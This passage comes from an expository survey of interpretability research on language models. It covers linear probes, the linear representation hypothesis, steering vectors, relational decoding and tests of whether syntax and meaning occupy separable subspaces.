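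These sentences are locally ambiguous. Three tokens in a row may come from one hidden symbol, or the last two may form a pair that happens to follow an unrelated token. The best possible predictor resolves this with the inside–outside algorithm. The inside pass works upwards, calculating how likely each hidden symbol is to produce each stretch of tokens. The outside pass works down, using the rest of the sentence to rule out symbols that fit only locally.

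Parley trained small GPT-style models to predict the last token of a sentence, without giving them any information about the trees. The loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus. Each plateau matched the loss Parley had calculated for a predictor with access to a certain amount of the tree. Parley then trained linear probes on the residual stream at four points in training to predict three of the hidden symbols in 27-token sentences.

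The symbols became linearly decodable in the order in which the model needed them. At first the model relied only on the last few tokens. The symbol behind tokens 22 to 24 became decodable next, followed by the one behind tokens 19 to 21. When the loss reached the lowest possible value, a probe could also read the higher-level symbol behind the first nine tokens. In 6- and 12-layer models, this last symbol became readable around the middle layer, and later layers steadily improved the prediction of the final token, much as the outside pass would.

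The study shows that a transformer trained only to predict a token can develop linearly readable information about the true parse, even without clues from meaning. It also comes closer than most probing studies to showing that the model uses this information, because each symbol appeared just when the loss reached a level that required it. But Parley did not confirm this by removing a symbol from the activations.

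These results do not settle what structural probes find in models of natural language. Parley's probes predicted the identity of hidden symbols, an ordinary classification task, not distances between words. English has no known set of rules that generates its sentences, so success on an artificial grammar cannot show that a language model's tree matches the one in the treebank, or that a probe trained on English does not rely on meaning. Parley did not examine how the models arrange the hidden symbols in activation space, and notes that the origin of the directions found by the polar probe is still unexplained.

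## Which aspects of meaning can be read linearly, and which cannot?

Linguists have no standard annotation of meaning comparable to a treebank, so researchers have mostly probed for one semantic feature at a time. Linear probes can read the sentiment of a review, the location of a city and the subject of a simple sentence. Linear methods do much worse on some relations between entities, such as who runs a company. Some features that probes read well also do not lie along a single direction. Most of this work appeals to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features as directions in activation space.

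### Versions of the hypothesis

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version. Defenders of the weak version can always reply that the counterexample was not among the "some", so nothing can refute it. The survey therefore proposes that every claim should name a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset. The claim should also state either that a linear map predicts the feature with an expected error below a fixed tolerance, or that a specified intervention changes the model's output in the matching way.

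Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on exactly how the feature is defined. The survey describes a study by Neel Nanda and colleagues in which linear probes read the board from a model trained on records of the game Othello. Probes for whether a stone was black or white were right 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the current player or the opponent reached 99%. A stone's colour is the exclusive-or of whose stone it is and whose turn it is, a pattern that a hyperplane cannot separate.

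### Reading, steering and word pairs

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims that people make when they say that a concept such as male versus female is a direction:

- The difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between those for "woman" and "man", and so on for other pairs.
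- A linear probe can read the concept from an activation.
- Adding a fixed vector to an activation changes the concept in the output and leaves other concepts alone.

At the last layer, the first claim implies the second. Write $x$ for the final activation and $u_y$ for the unembedding vector of word $y$, so that the probability of $y$ is proportional to $e^{x\cdot u_y}$. If every male–female pair differs by a positive multiple $\alpha$ of one vector $g$, then

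$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})}=x\cdot(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})=\alpha\,x\cdot g .$$

The multiple $\alpha$ can vary from pair to pair, but the direction $g$ stays the same. A trained probe might find a different direction. For example, if the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, the probe could rely on language to predict gender.

Steering requires another vector, $h$. Adding $h$ to $x$ changes the log odds of "queen" over "king" by $\alpha\,h\cdot g$. It also changes the log odds of French over English by a multiple of $h\cdot g'$, where $g'$ is the direction for language. A good vector for steering gender therefore has $h\cdot g>0$ but $h\cdot g'=0$ for every concept that can vary independently of gender. Suppose that $g=(1,0)$ and $g'=(0.6,0.8)$. Adding $g$ would make the output more female and more French, whereas adding $h=(1,-0.75)$ would change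 only the gender.

Park and colleagues connect the two vectors through a symmetric, positive definite matrix $M$, chosen so that $g^{\top}Mg'=0$ whenever two concepts can vary independently. The vector $h=Mg$ then meets both conditions for steering. They call $g^{\top}Mg'$ the causal inner product. If it replaces the ordinary dot product for measuring lengths and angles, the vectors for independent concepts are at right angles, and the directions for reading and steering coincide.

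The ordinary dot product can be replaced because training does not single it out. Multiplying every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every final activation by $(A^{-1})^{\top}$ leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Parallel vectors stay parallel, but the angles between other vectors can change, so claims about parallel word pairs still hold, while claims about cosines may not. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

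To estimate $M$, Park and colleagues assume that independent concepts are uncorrelated across the words of the vocabulary. The inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors then has the required property. Other matrices do too, and Park and colleagues have no principled reason for preferring this one.

A test of the theory on Llama-2-7B covered 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capitals of countries and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, word pairs differed along a shared direction far more than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The French–Spanish direction, computed only from word pairs, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text. Adding the male–female steering vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five.

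The interventions are better evidence than the orthogonality. Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that random directions are also nearly orthogonal in so many dimensions, and that rescaling by the covariance can itself make directions nearly orthogonal. The method also covers only two-valued concepts that pairs of single tokens can express (*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, 2025).

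### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, ask why next-word training should make such differences parallel. They reduce language to a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female, with a different word for each combination of values. A context determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender.

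Their first argument concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the model has learned the same odds of female over male in all of them, whatever the values of the other concepts. Then for every such context,

$$x\cdot(u_{\text{queen}}-u_{\text{king}})=x\cdot(u_{\text{woman}}-u_{\text{man}}).$$

The two differences have the same dot product with all these activations, so they are equal within the subspace the activations span. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is too strict for real language.

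Their other argument uses contexts that determine gender, such as "She is the". Here "king" should have a probability of zero, which the model's output function can approach but never reach, so training keeps raising the score of "queen" relative to that of "king". In a simplified version of this problem, gradient descent turns the difference between the two words' vectors towards the direction that separates female contexts from male ones by the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts, not the word pair, so the differences for all such pairs become parallel.

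The proof assumes that activations and unembedding vectors can vary independently, without a network computing them. The result therefore doesn't depend on the transformer architecture, but it also doesn't account for what a transformer's layers do. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Jiang and colleagues also compared Llama-2-7B's activations on French and Spanish versions of the same passages. The difference in activations was closer to the French–Spanish word direction than to unrelated directions, but the cosine similarities were much lower than in the simulations.

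Both theories apply only to the last layer. Lee and colleagues note that probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why.

### Sentiment, places and dates

Sentiment is among the clearest successes for linear probes, as Sadeghi and Becker showed. Lee and colleagues list similar findings from Tigges and colleagues, who studied film reviews in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, and from Turner and colleagues, who made outputs more positive by adding a vector. In both studies the effects peaked in the middle layers and weakened towards the end. However, single words such as "awful" often reveal a review's verdict, so a probe for it may need little more than the average of the word meanings.

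Coordinates and dates are numbers, so the probe for them is a linear regression. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used such probes on Llama-2 and Pythia models to predict the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, they found linear representations of space and time at several scales. Accuracy stopped improving about halfway through the layers. Reading a location takes two directions, one for latitude and one for longitude. A probe that detected only the country would already come close to the right coordinates for most towns, so a good score on a world map does not prove that the model places towns correctly within a country.

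### Categories and hierarchies

The word-pair method does not suit a category such as "animal", which has no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, represent each category by a vector with a definite length instead of a bare direction. A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, then forms the corners of a polytope, in this case a triangle. Their theory also predicts that what distinguishes a subcategory is at right angles to its parent:

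$$(v_{\text{mammal}}-v_{\text{animal}})\cdot v_{\text{animal}}=0 .$$

They report confirming the theory in Gemma and LLaMA-3 models, using more than 900 concepts from the lexical database WordNet.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that these polytopes and right angles appear almost everywhere, including where the theory does not predict them. Three vectors in general position always form a triangle, so finding one is little evidence about how a model represents mammals and birds. The comparison with random parents is also weak. Replacing $v_{\text{animal}}$ with a random vector $v$ makes the expression about $-\lVert v\rVert^2$, since $v_{\text{mammal}}\cdot v$ is close to zero in high dimensions. As Lee and colleagues point out, the contrast mostly reflects the nonzero length of $v$. The geometry is therefore poor evidence that models encode hierarchy, though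 this critique does not count against a probe that can identify animal words it was not trained on.

### Relations between entities

A relation such as "is the capital of" connects two entities, so a classifier with a few fixed labels is not enough. Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used an affine map for each relation. From the activation $s$ at the subject, for example "France", the map computes

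$$\hat o=Ws+b,$$

and the unembedding then turns $\hat o$ into a predicted word, ideally "Paris". They obtained $W$ from the model itself, by measuring how small changes in $s$ affect the final activation when the prompt states the relation. The map's faithfulness is the share of subjects for which it predicts the same word as the full model.

Faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. For company CEOs, no linear method tested exceeded 6%, although the model, GPT-J, correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The researchers inferred that the model retrieves such facts nonlinearly.

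A high faithfulness score can also mislead. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) points out that if the model gives the same default answer for most subjects, a map that always produces that answer will appear faithful. Faithfulness therefore needs a majority-class baseline, just as ordinary probing accuracy does. The same paper measured how well an affine map fits the activations for 28 relations. This fit correlated with faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90 in models from four families, so the differences between relations are not an artifact of one scoring method.

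Two explanations for these differences concern the subject more than the relation. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found that linear maps in GPT-J and OLMo 7B succeed when the subject and object often occur together in the training data and fail when they rarely do. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) trained a linear readout for each type of entity to predict how Olmo-3-7B continues the prompt "{} is known for". They then checked how highly this readout ranked the model's answers to 28 specific relations it had not been trained on. Across relations, the ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. Faithfulness ranged from near zero for a person's father to near the maximum for a country's capital.

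On this account, the vector for "France" already brings "Paris" close to the output before the model reads a question, but a person's vector does not do the same for the father's name. The model may have to look up the father after reading the question. A correlation of 0.74 still leaves much of the variation unexplained.

The estimation method also matters. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, extended the idea from entities to sentences. They asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B questions about a sentence, such as what tense it was in, and recorded the probability of each answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict those probabilities from the activation for the sentence without the question. The table shows how well the probe's answers in a middle layer matched the model's preferred answers. Agreement is measured by F1 score,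 which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms.

| Question about the sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 20 languages is it in? | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Is it in the past, present or future tense? | at least 0.9 | at least 0.9 |
| Is it true? | at least 0.9 | about 0.9 |
| Does it state an opinion or a fact? | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The older method, based on small changes to the activation, came close to these results only for truth. A relation may therefore be linear even if that method fails to decode it.

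The probe predicts the model's answers, which can be wrong. Llama was no better than the majority-class baseline at telling opinions from facts, yet the probe predicted Llama's answers with a score of 0.88. In Llama, language and tense were readable from the early layers, while truth and opinion were most readable in the middle layers.

### Who did what to whom

"The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor" contain the same words. If an activation were a sum of one vector per word, the two sentences would have the same activation, and no probe could recover who saw whom. A model could use a separate direction for every combination of word and role, such as "actor as subject", but it would need very many, and they would not capture what "actor as subject" and "actor as object" have in common.

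A tensor product representation avoids this by combining each content word, called a filler, with its role. Fillers have vectors $f$, roles have vectors $r$, and the sentence becomes a sum of products:

$$T=f_{\text{actor}}\,r_{\text{subj}}^{\top}+f_{\text{see}}\,r_{\text{verb}}^{\top}+f_{\text{chef}}\,r_{\text{obj}}^{\top}.$$

Swapping the actor and the chef changes $T$. Multiplying $T$ by a vector $q$ recovers the subject if $q$ has a dot product of 1 with $r_{\text{subj}}$ and 0 with the other two role vectors. The verb and object terms vanish, leaving $Tq=f_{\text{actor}}$. This step, called unbinding, is linear. A suitable $q$ exists whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

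Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested whether real activations have this form. They generated sentences with the pattern "the … will … the …" from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They trained filler vectors, role vectors and a linear map $A$ with an offset $b$ so that $A\,\text{vec}(T)+b$ matched the model's activation at the full stop, where $\text{vec}(T)$ lists the entries of $T$ as one vector. The fit explained more than 60% of the variance in three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B) and more than 90% in three models designed to produce sentence vectors.

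They used this fit to build probes without training a classifier. They applied the pseudoinverse of $A$ to an activation to estimate $T$, unbound the chosen role, and compared the result with each filler vector. Each step is linear, so the whole procedure is a linear probe. The constructed probes largely matched the accuracy of trained probes for subject, verb and object. Two separately trained probes could use unrelated directions for "actor" as subject and as object, but the constructed probes use the same vector for "actor" in both roles and differ only in how they unbind it. Their success suggests that the models reuse a word's representation across roles.

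Zhang and McCoy also changed how the model represented a sentence's subject during a run. After a sentence such as "the linguist will see the student", the prompt continued "the student will be seen by the", so the correct next word was "linguist". Researchers normally test this by copying in an activation from a run with a different subject. Zhang and McCoy instead computed the change from the filler and role vectors. The two methods had almost identical effects, with a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models.

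In these experiments, the subject was always the second word of the sentence, so the role vectors may encode position instead of grammatical or semantic role. Distinguishing position from role would require a test with varied sentences, in which the agent can come first or last.

### Features on a circle

Some features need more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Two directions are enough to describe a circle, but most points on it need both. Because training favors using few directions at a time, the autoencoder tends to learn many similar directions, each pointing to a different part of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped similar directions, rebuilt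 the activations from one group at a time, and examined the shapes they formed. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay in order around a circle.

A linear probe can still identify each day of the week perfectly. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and the probe's weight vector is Monday's position, Monday scores 1, Sunday and Tuesday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. The same method works for the other six days. All seven probe directions lie in one plane, even though seven perfect probes would suggest seven separate features.

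The other two versions of the hypothesis fail for the circle. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday differ in direction by about 51 degrees, so moving every day forward by one requires a rotation rather than adding a fixed vector. Linear probes also fail if the classes alternate around the circle. In the plane of the circle, a straight line can separate the weekend from the other days but cannot separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

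Two dimensions alone do not make a feature irreducible, since latitude and longitude also take two. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. They test this in two ways:

- They rotate the axes to make the mutual information between the two coordinates as small as possible. If it stays well above zero, the parts are not independent. On a circle, one coordinate always narrows the other to two values.
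- They look for the narrow straight band that contains the most points. If two parts were never active together, many points would have a value of zero for one of them and would lie in such a band. On the ideal circle of days, a narrow band holds at most two of the seven.

The days of the week looked less reducible than typical groups of directions on both measures. These measures describe only the shape of the features, so Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did arithmetic with days and months. They found evidence that the models use the circles to compute. They describe the features as linear in one sense, because each circle lies in a small linear subspace.

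Lee and colleagues list other shapes, including spirals for numbers in addition problems. They also describe recurrent networks that encode a token's position by a vector's length instead of its direction. A linear probe can fail entirely on that encoding, as it would on the cluster and surrounding shell described earlier.

### Linear to read, nonlinear in effect

A feature can be easy to separate even when no single direction explains how it affects the output. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters represent instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." They used 200 rewordings of the instruction for each of their contrasting tasks. A linear probe on the activation at the instruction's last token identified the task with more than 98% accuracy.

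They then ran the models on a question without its instruction and replaced the vector at a filler token with one from a run that had included the instruction. Replacing it at two layers often helped far more than the effect of each layer alone would predict. When the question was whether an animal can fly, replacing the vector at both layers 3 and 7 worked well in a 1-billion-parameter model, but replacing it at only one of them worked much less well. Statistical tests supported the pattern in every model and task.

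Part of this could come from their main measure, the reciprocal of the right answer's rank, which rises by 0.9 when the answer moves from tenth place to first but by 0.09 when it moves from hundredth to tenth. But the 7-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern in the answer's raw score. The replacement at layer 7 also overwrites whatever the one at layer 3 left at that token, so the earlier replacement can affect the answer only through later tokens that read the vector between those layers.

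Many methods for tracing a model's computation assume that the effects of such vectors are additive. The result counts against that assumption, but it is consistent with the claim that a probe can read the instruction linearly.

### Separability during a reasoning step

A feature can also become easier or harder to separate as the model writes. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had Ministral 3 8B Reasoning solve 256 nested logical expressions, each with 31 operations, one operation at a time. The model got 99% of the final answers right, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

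At each step, they tested how well the activations separated expressions in which a given operation came out true from those in which it came out false. Separability alone would be uninformative with only 256 points in thousands of dimensions, so they measured manifold capacity, which is 2 divided by the number of dimensions a random projection must keep for the two classes to stay separable. A high capacity means that the classes stay separable even after the projection discards most of the dimensions.

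The capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote that operation's result, then fell almost to its baseline. It rose again, but less, when a later operation needed the result. Yet trained probes stayed above 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations. Chun and colleagues conclude that the model retains the information but arranges it for easy use only when a computation requires it.

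The capacity rose the second time even when the model had to mask the earlier results with asterisks, which suggests that the rise did not occur only because the model was about to write them again. The same pattern appeared in two other models, and in a task that required comparing facts about a loan applicant with written criteria. Both tasks have a fixed order of steps, which makes it possible to line up the activations, so the pattern may not hold for open-ended reasoning. Even when capacity falls, a trained probe can still find a direction along which a result can be read, so later blocks may still be able to use it.

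## Do syntax and meaning occupy separate subspaces?

Linear probes can read both grammatical patterns and aspects of meaning from the residual stream, often at the same token. A model might store the two in different subspaces, or it might mix them so that no edit can remove one without damaging the other. In a similar dispute about language itself, Chomsky and the generative tradition treat syntax as an autonomous system, while functionalists regard grammar and meaning as closely entangled. Two studies from 2026 found that linear methods can partly separate syntax from meaning in language models, but neither tested whether a model's output depends on the two separately.

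### Double dissociation

Some patients with brain damage can no longer recognise faces but still recognise objects, and others show the opposite. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and infer that the two abilities rely on separate parts of the brain. Patients who had lost only face recognition would be weak evidence on their own, because faces might be harder to recognise than objects, so that any damage would affect face recognition first.

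The same standard works for activations. If syntax and meaning are separate, projecting out one subspace should bring a syntax probe down to its baseline and leave a probe for meaning as accurate as before. Projecting out another subspace should do the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, express the result as a single number, the double dissociation index:

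$$\text{DDI}=\max\big(0,\ \min(\Delta_1,\Delta_2)-\max(\delta_1,\delta_2)\big).$$

Here $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the intended drops in accuracy from the two removals, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the unintended drops on the other task. The index is high only if both removals lower accuracy on their target tasks and neither lowers it much on the other task.

They applied it to small recurrent networks trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Removing a learned motion subspace lowered motion accuracy from 87% to 51%, but colour accuracy only to 84%. Removing the colour subspace lowered colour accuracy to 56% and motion accuracy only to 85%. The smaller intended drop is about 31 points and the larger unintended drop is about 4, so the index is about 0.28.

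### Why a low cosine is not enough

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so a low cosine between two probe directions is weak evidence that a model keeps two features apart, though researchers sometimes rely on it. Even whole subspaces overlap little by chance. For example, projecting a random 64-dimensional subspace out of a 4,096-dimensional space removes on average only 64/4,096, or 1.6%, of a vector's squared length.

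Directions can also be orthogonal because a researcher made them so. The Gram–Schmidt procedure subtracts from each direction in a list its components along the earlier ones. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, applied it to probe directions for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, then cited the largest remaining cosine, 0.069, as confirmation that the model's own geometry is orthogonal. That cosine can't confirm this because it was measured after the correction.

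Even features at right angles are not necessarily separate. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the class means differed only in the first coordinate, but the noise in the two coordinates was correlated. Suppose the classes are grammatical and the second coordinate encodes some aspect of meaning. Although the two features are at right angles, projecting out the second coordinate lowers the best syntax probe's accuracy from 95% to 84%, because the probe was using that coordinate to cancel noise in the first.

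Features also don't need to be orthogonal to be separable. If a model writes two features with strengths $a$ and $b$ along unit vectors $u$ and $v$ whose cosine is 0.6, projecting out $u$ leaves $b(v-0.6u)$. This remainder is 80% as long as $bv$, but a probe can still read $b$ from it.

In networks that judged motion and colour, Saha and colleagues used linear regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion and the one that best predicted the colour. Each direction explained about 77% of the variance in its feature, and the two were nearly orthogonal (cosine −0.03). But projecting out either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The networks depended on subspaces of several dimensions, which single directions did not capture.

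### Removing a sentence's pattern or its meaning

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tried to remove syntax and meaning from the activations of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They used chatbots to generate 2,098 English sentences with 96 part-of-speech patterns. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", for example, have the same pattern but unrelated meanings. They paired each sentence with a paraphrase that had a different structure, and with translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish.

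From these they computed two averages, or centroids, for each sentence. The syntax centroid $S$ is the mean activation of other sentences with the same pattern. Their meanings vary, so most of the meaning should average out. The meaning centroid $T$ is the mean activation of the six translations, which share a meaning but differ in words and grammar. Neither average includes the original sentence or its paraphrase. To remove syntax from a sentence's vector $x$, they projected out the direction of its syntax centroid:

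$$x\;\mapsto\;x-\frac{x\cdot S}{\lVert S\rVert^2}\,S .$$

They removed meaning in the same way, with $T$ in place of $S$. Subtracting the whole centroid would have been a mistake because, if a sentence and its paraphrase contained almost none of it, the subtraction would add the same component to both and make them look more alike.

Acevedo and colleagues measured the damage with two tests. In one, a linear classifier had to identify which of the 96 patterns a sentence had. In the other, they ranked all the paraphrases by their cosine with a sentence's vector and counted how often the right one was in the top three. As a control, they also removed the centroids of randomly chosen patterns or sentences. The table gives the best score at any layer for DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller models.

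| Removed | Pattern accuracy, DeepSeek-V3 | Pattern accuracy, Qwen2-7B | Pattern accuracy, Gemma3-12B | Paraphrase recall, DeepSeek-V3 | Paraphrase recall, Qwen2-7B | Paraphrase recall, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
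| Random syntax centroid | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Random meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The results fit the pattern of a double dissociation in all three models. Removing syntax even made paraphrases slightly easier to find. A sentence and its paraphrase have different structures, so the syntactic part of the vector makes them harder to match.

The removal of meaning is the weaker half of the double dissociation because it reduces recall only slightly. This limits the double dissociation index to 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.25 for Qwen2 and 0.13 for Gemma3. Guessing among well over a thousand paraphrases would succeed less than 1% of the time, so a recall of 0.66 means that most of the information needed to match a sentence with its paraphrase survived. Shared words may account for some of the remaining recall, since a sentence and its paraphrase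 could have up to 65% of their words in common.

The drop in pattern accuracy is harder to interpret than it looks. Acevedo and colleagues trained the classifier on unedited sentences and did not retrain it after the removal. The edit also depends on the label, because it removes the direction of each sentence's own pattern, which specifically lowers the classifier's score for the right answer. The random control instead removes evidence for a wrong answer, which would reduce accuracy little in any case.

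The edited vector still reveals the pattern. It is exactly orthogonal to its own syntax centroid and almost certainly not to the other 95, so anyone with the list of centroids could identify the pattern by finding the centroid whose dot product with the vector is zero. The result therefore shows that the classifier relied on the centroid direction, but not that the edit erased the information.

A stricter test would project all 96 pattern centroids out of every sentence and then train a new classifier. This would also test for a subspace in the ordinary sense, one that is the same for every sentence. Doing the same for meaning would remove many more dimensions, possibly about 2,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 7,168, because there are about as many meaning centroids as sentences.

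### When two measures of meaning disagree

Acevedo and colleagues also compared whole neighbourhoods of sentences. Suppose that the nearest neighbour of one English sentence is another sentence about cooking. If the activations encode meaning, the paraphrases of these two sentences should be close to each other as well. To measure this, let $r^A_{ij}$ be the rank of sentence $j$ among the neighbours of sentence $i$ in the original set, and $r^B_{ij}$ the rank of their paraphrases in the other set. For $N$ sentences, the similarity is

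$$1-\frac{1}{N^2}\Big(\sum_{i,j:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}+\sum_{i,j:\,r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\Big).$$

If the two sets are unrelated, the average rank is about $N/2$, each sum is about $N^2/2$, and the similarity is 0. If nearest neighbours always correspond, the similarity is close to 1. The same formula measures syntactic similarity when the second set contains sentences with the same patterns and unrelated meanings.

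By this measure, removing the meaning centroids left syntactic similarity largely intact at every layer, and removing random meaning centroids had a comparable effect. The table's best layer for identifying patterns might have been an early one, where there was little meaning to remove, but the neighbourhood results cover the central layers too.

By contrast, removing the syntax centroids lowered the similarity between sentences and their paraphrases, especially in the central layers, although it had raised paraphrase recall. Removing random syntax centroids lowered similarity less, so the effect is partly specific to the sentence's own syntactic pattern. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that removing syntax also removes information that matters for meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

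The two measures can disagree because recall compares a sentence directly with its paraphrase, while the neighbourhood measure compares the sentence's distances to other sentences with the paraphrase's distances to other paraphrases. An edit could change many of those distances and still leave each sentence closest to its own paraphrase.

The patterns may also carry some meaning. "We must carefully observe the rules", "We can barely see the stars" and "You could neatly arrange the items" share a pattern, but they also all describe what people must or can do, and how. Their centroid would include that shared content. A paraphrase such as "The rules must be followed with care" keeps it, so removing the centroid could weaken a broad resemblance that helps determine which sentences are neighbours. That resemblance would help little in picking one paraphrase out of more than a thousand.

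This explanation is untested. An experiment could test it by varying the pattern independently of such broad themes, or by reporting recall at every layer, since the recall figures come from the best layer and the damage to neighbourhoods was greatest in the middle layers. For now, the evidence that syntax survives the removal of meaning is stronger than the evidence that meaning survives the removal of syntax.

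### Where each kind of information is strongest

Syntax and meaning also vary differently across layers. When Acevedo and colleagues concatenated the vectors of a sentence's last six tokens, syntactic similarity stayed above 0.7 throughout DeepSeek-V3. Averaging the vectors instead, which discards token order, lowered it, but it stayed above 0.4. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. Averaging raised it, probably because paraphrases express the same content in a different order. In Gemma3-12B, paraphrase similarity peaked much earlier and then dipped.

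A related measure is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along each centroid. The syntax share was larger in the early layers and the meaning share in the middle layers, but together they never exceeded about 40%. More translations would probably not have helped much, because removing meaning had almost the same effect with four languages as with six. The rest of the vector may contain syntax and meaning that a single average misses, as well as other information.

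The researchers made the two centroids orthogonal before dividing up the length, so the shares don't measure whether the centroids are orthogonal in the model. The cosine between them averaged about 0.1 before this step. That is larger than the 0.01 typical of random directions in 7,168 dimensions, but projecting out one centroid would still reduce the squared length of the other by only a percent or two. Unsurprisingly, then, removing one centroid usually left the other kind of information in place.

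Syntax and meaning also emerge at different times during training. In Pythia-6.9B, the syntax centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early on, while the share for meaning grew later. This fits Li and Subramani's finding that inflection can be decoded from early in training.

Acevedo and colleagues see their results as compatible with the view that syntax is autonomous, but their measure of syntax is coarse for that purpose. A part-of-speech pattern is a list of word classes in order, and a model could encode it by storing each word's class at its own token, without representing the tree that connects the words. For example, "She cut the bread with a knife" and "She met the man with a beard" have the same pattern but different trees, because "with a knife" modifies "cut" while "with a beard" modifies "the man". Such ambiguity was rare in the samples they checked,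 but the experiment still cannot show that a model's representation of the tree survives when meaning is removed. The jabberwocky experiments, in which structural probes did worse on made-up words, suggest that trees are more closely tied to meaning than word classes are. The sentences Acevedo and colleagues used were also at most ten words long, too short for many of the constructions that structural probes handle poorly.

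### Rotating syntax and meaning apart

Instead of removing averages, Saha and colleagues trained one linear map to sort the activations of a language model into three blocks. For a sentence vector $h$, the map $Q$ gives

$$Qh=(z_{\text{syn}},\;z_{\text{sem}},\;z_{\text{rest}}),$$

where the last block keeps everything that belongs to neither of the others. The same map applies to every sentence, so each block corresponds to a fixed subspace. They compared three kinds of map:

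- A permutation only reorders the coordinates. It can succeed only if some coordinates already specialise in syntax and others in meaning.
- An orthogonal map can rotate the space, so the subspaces need not line up with the coordinates, but they must be at right angles.
- An invertible map can also stretch and shear the space, so the subspaces may meet at other angles.

The training data were about 3,900 sentences from a corpus of paraphrases, each with a paraphrase and a generated sentence that had the same grammatical template but different words. The loss for the syntax block rewards the map for placing a sentence $x$ close to its grammatical match $x^+$ and far from other sentences $x_j^-$:

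$$-\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_{\text{syn}}(x),\,z_{\text{syn}}(x^+))/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\,\text{sim}(z_{\text{syn}}(x),\,z_{\text{syn}}(x_j^-))/\tau}} .$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is a similarity score and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The loss for the meaning block has the same form but uses paraphrases as the matches.

The researchers tested the maps on 627 new sentences from a brain-imaging study. In the syntax test, they mixed one grammatical match with 70 paraphrases and checked whether the match was among the sentence's nearest neighbours in each block. In the meaning test, they mixed one paraphrase with 70 grammatical matches. The scores in the table are relative. A syntax score of 0.94 means the grammatical match was among the nearest neighbours in the meaning block only 6% as often as in the syntax block. A score of 0 means the two blocks did equally well.

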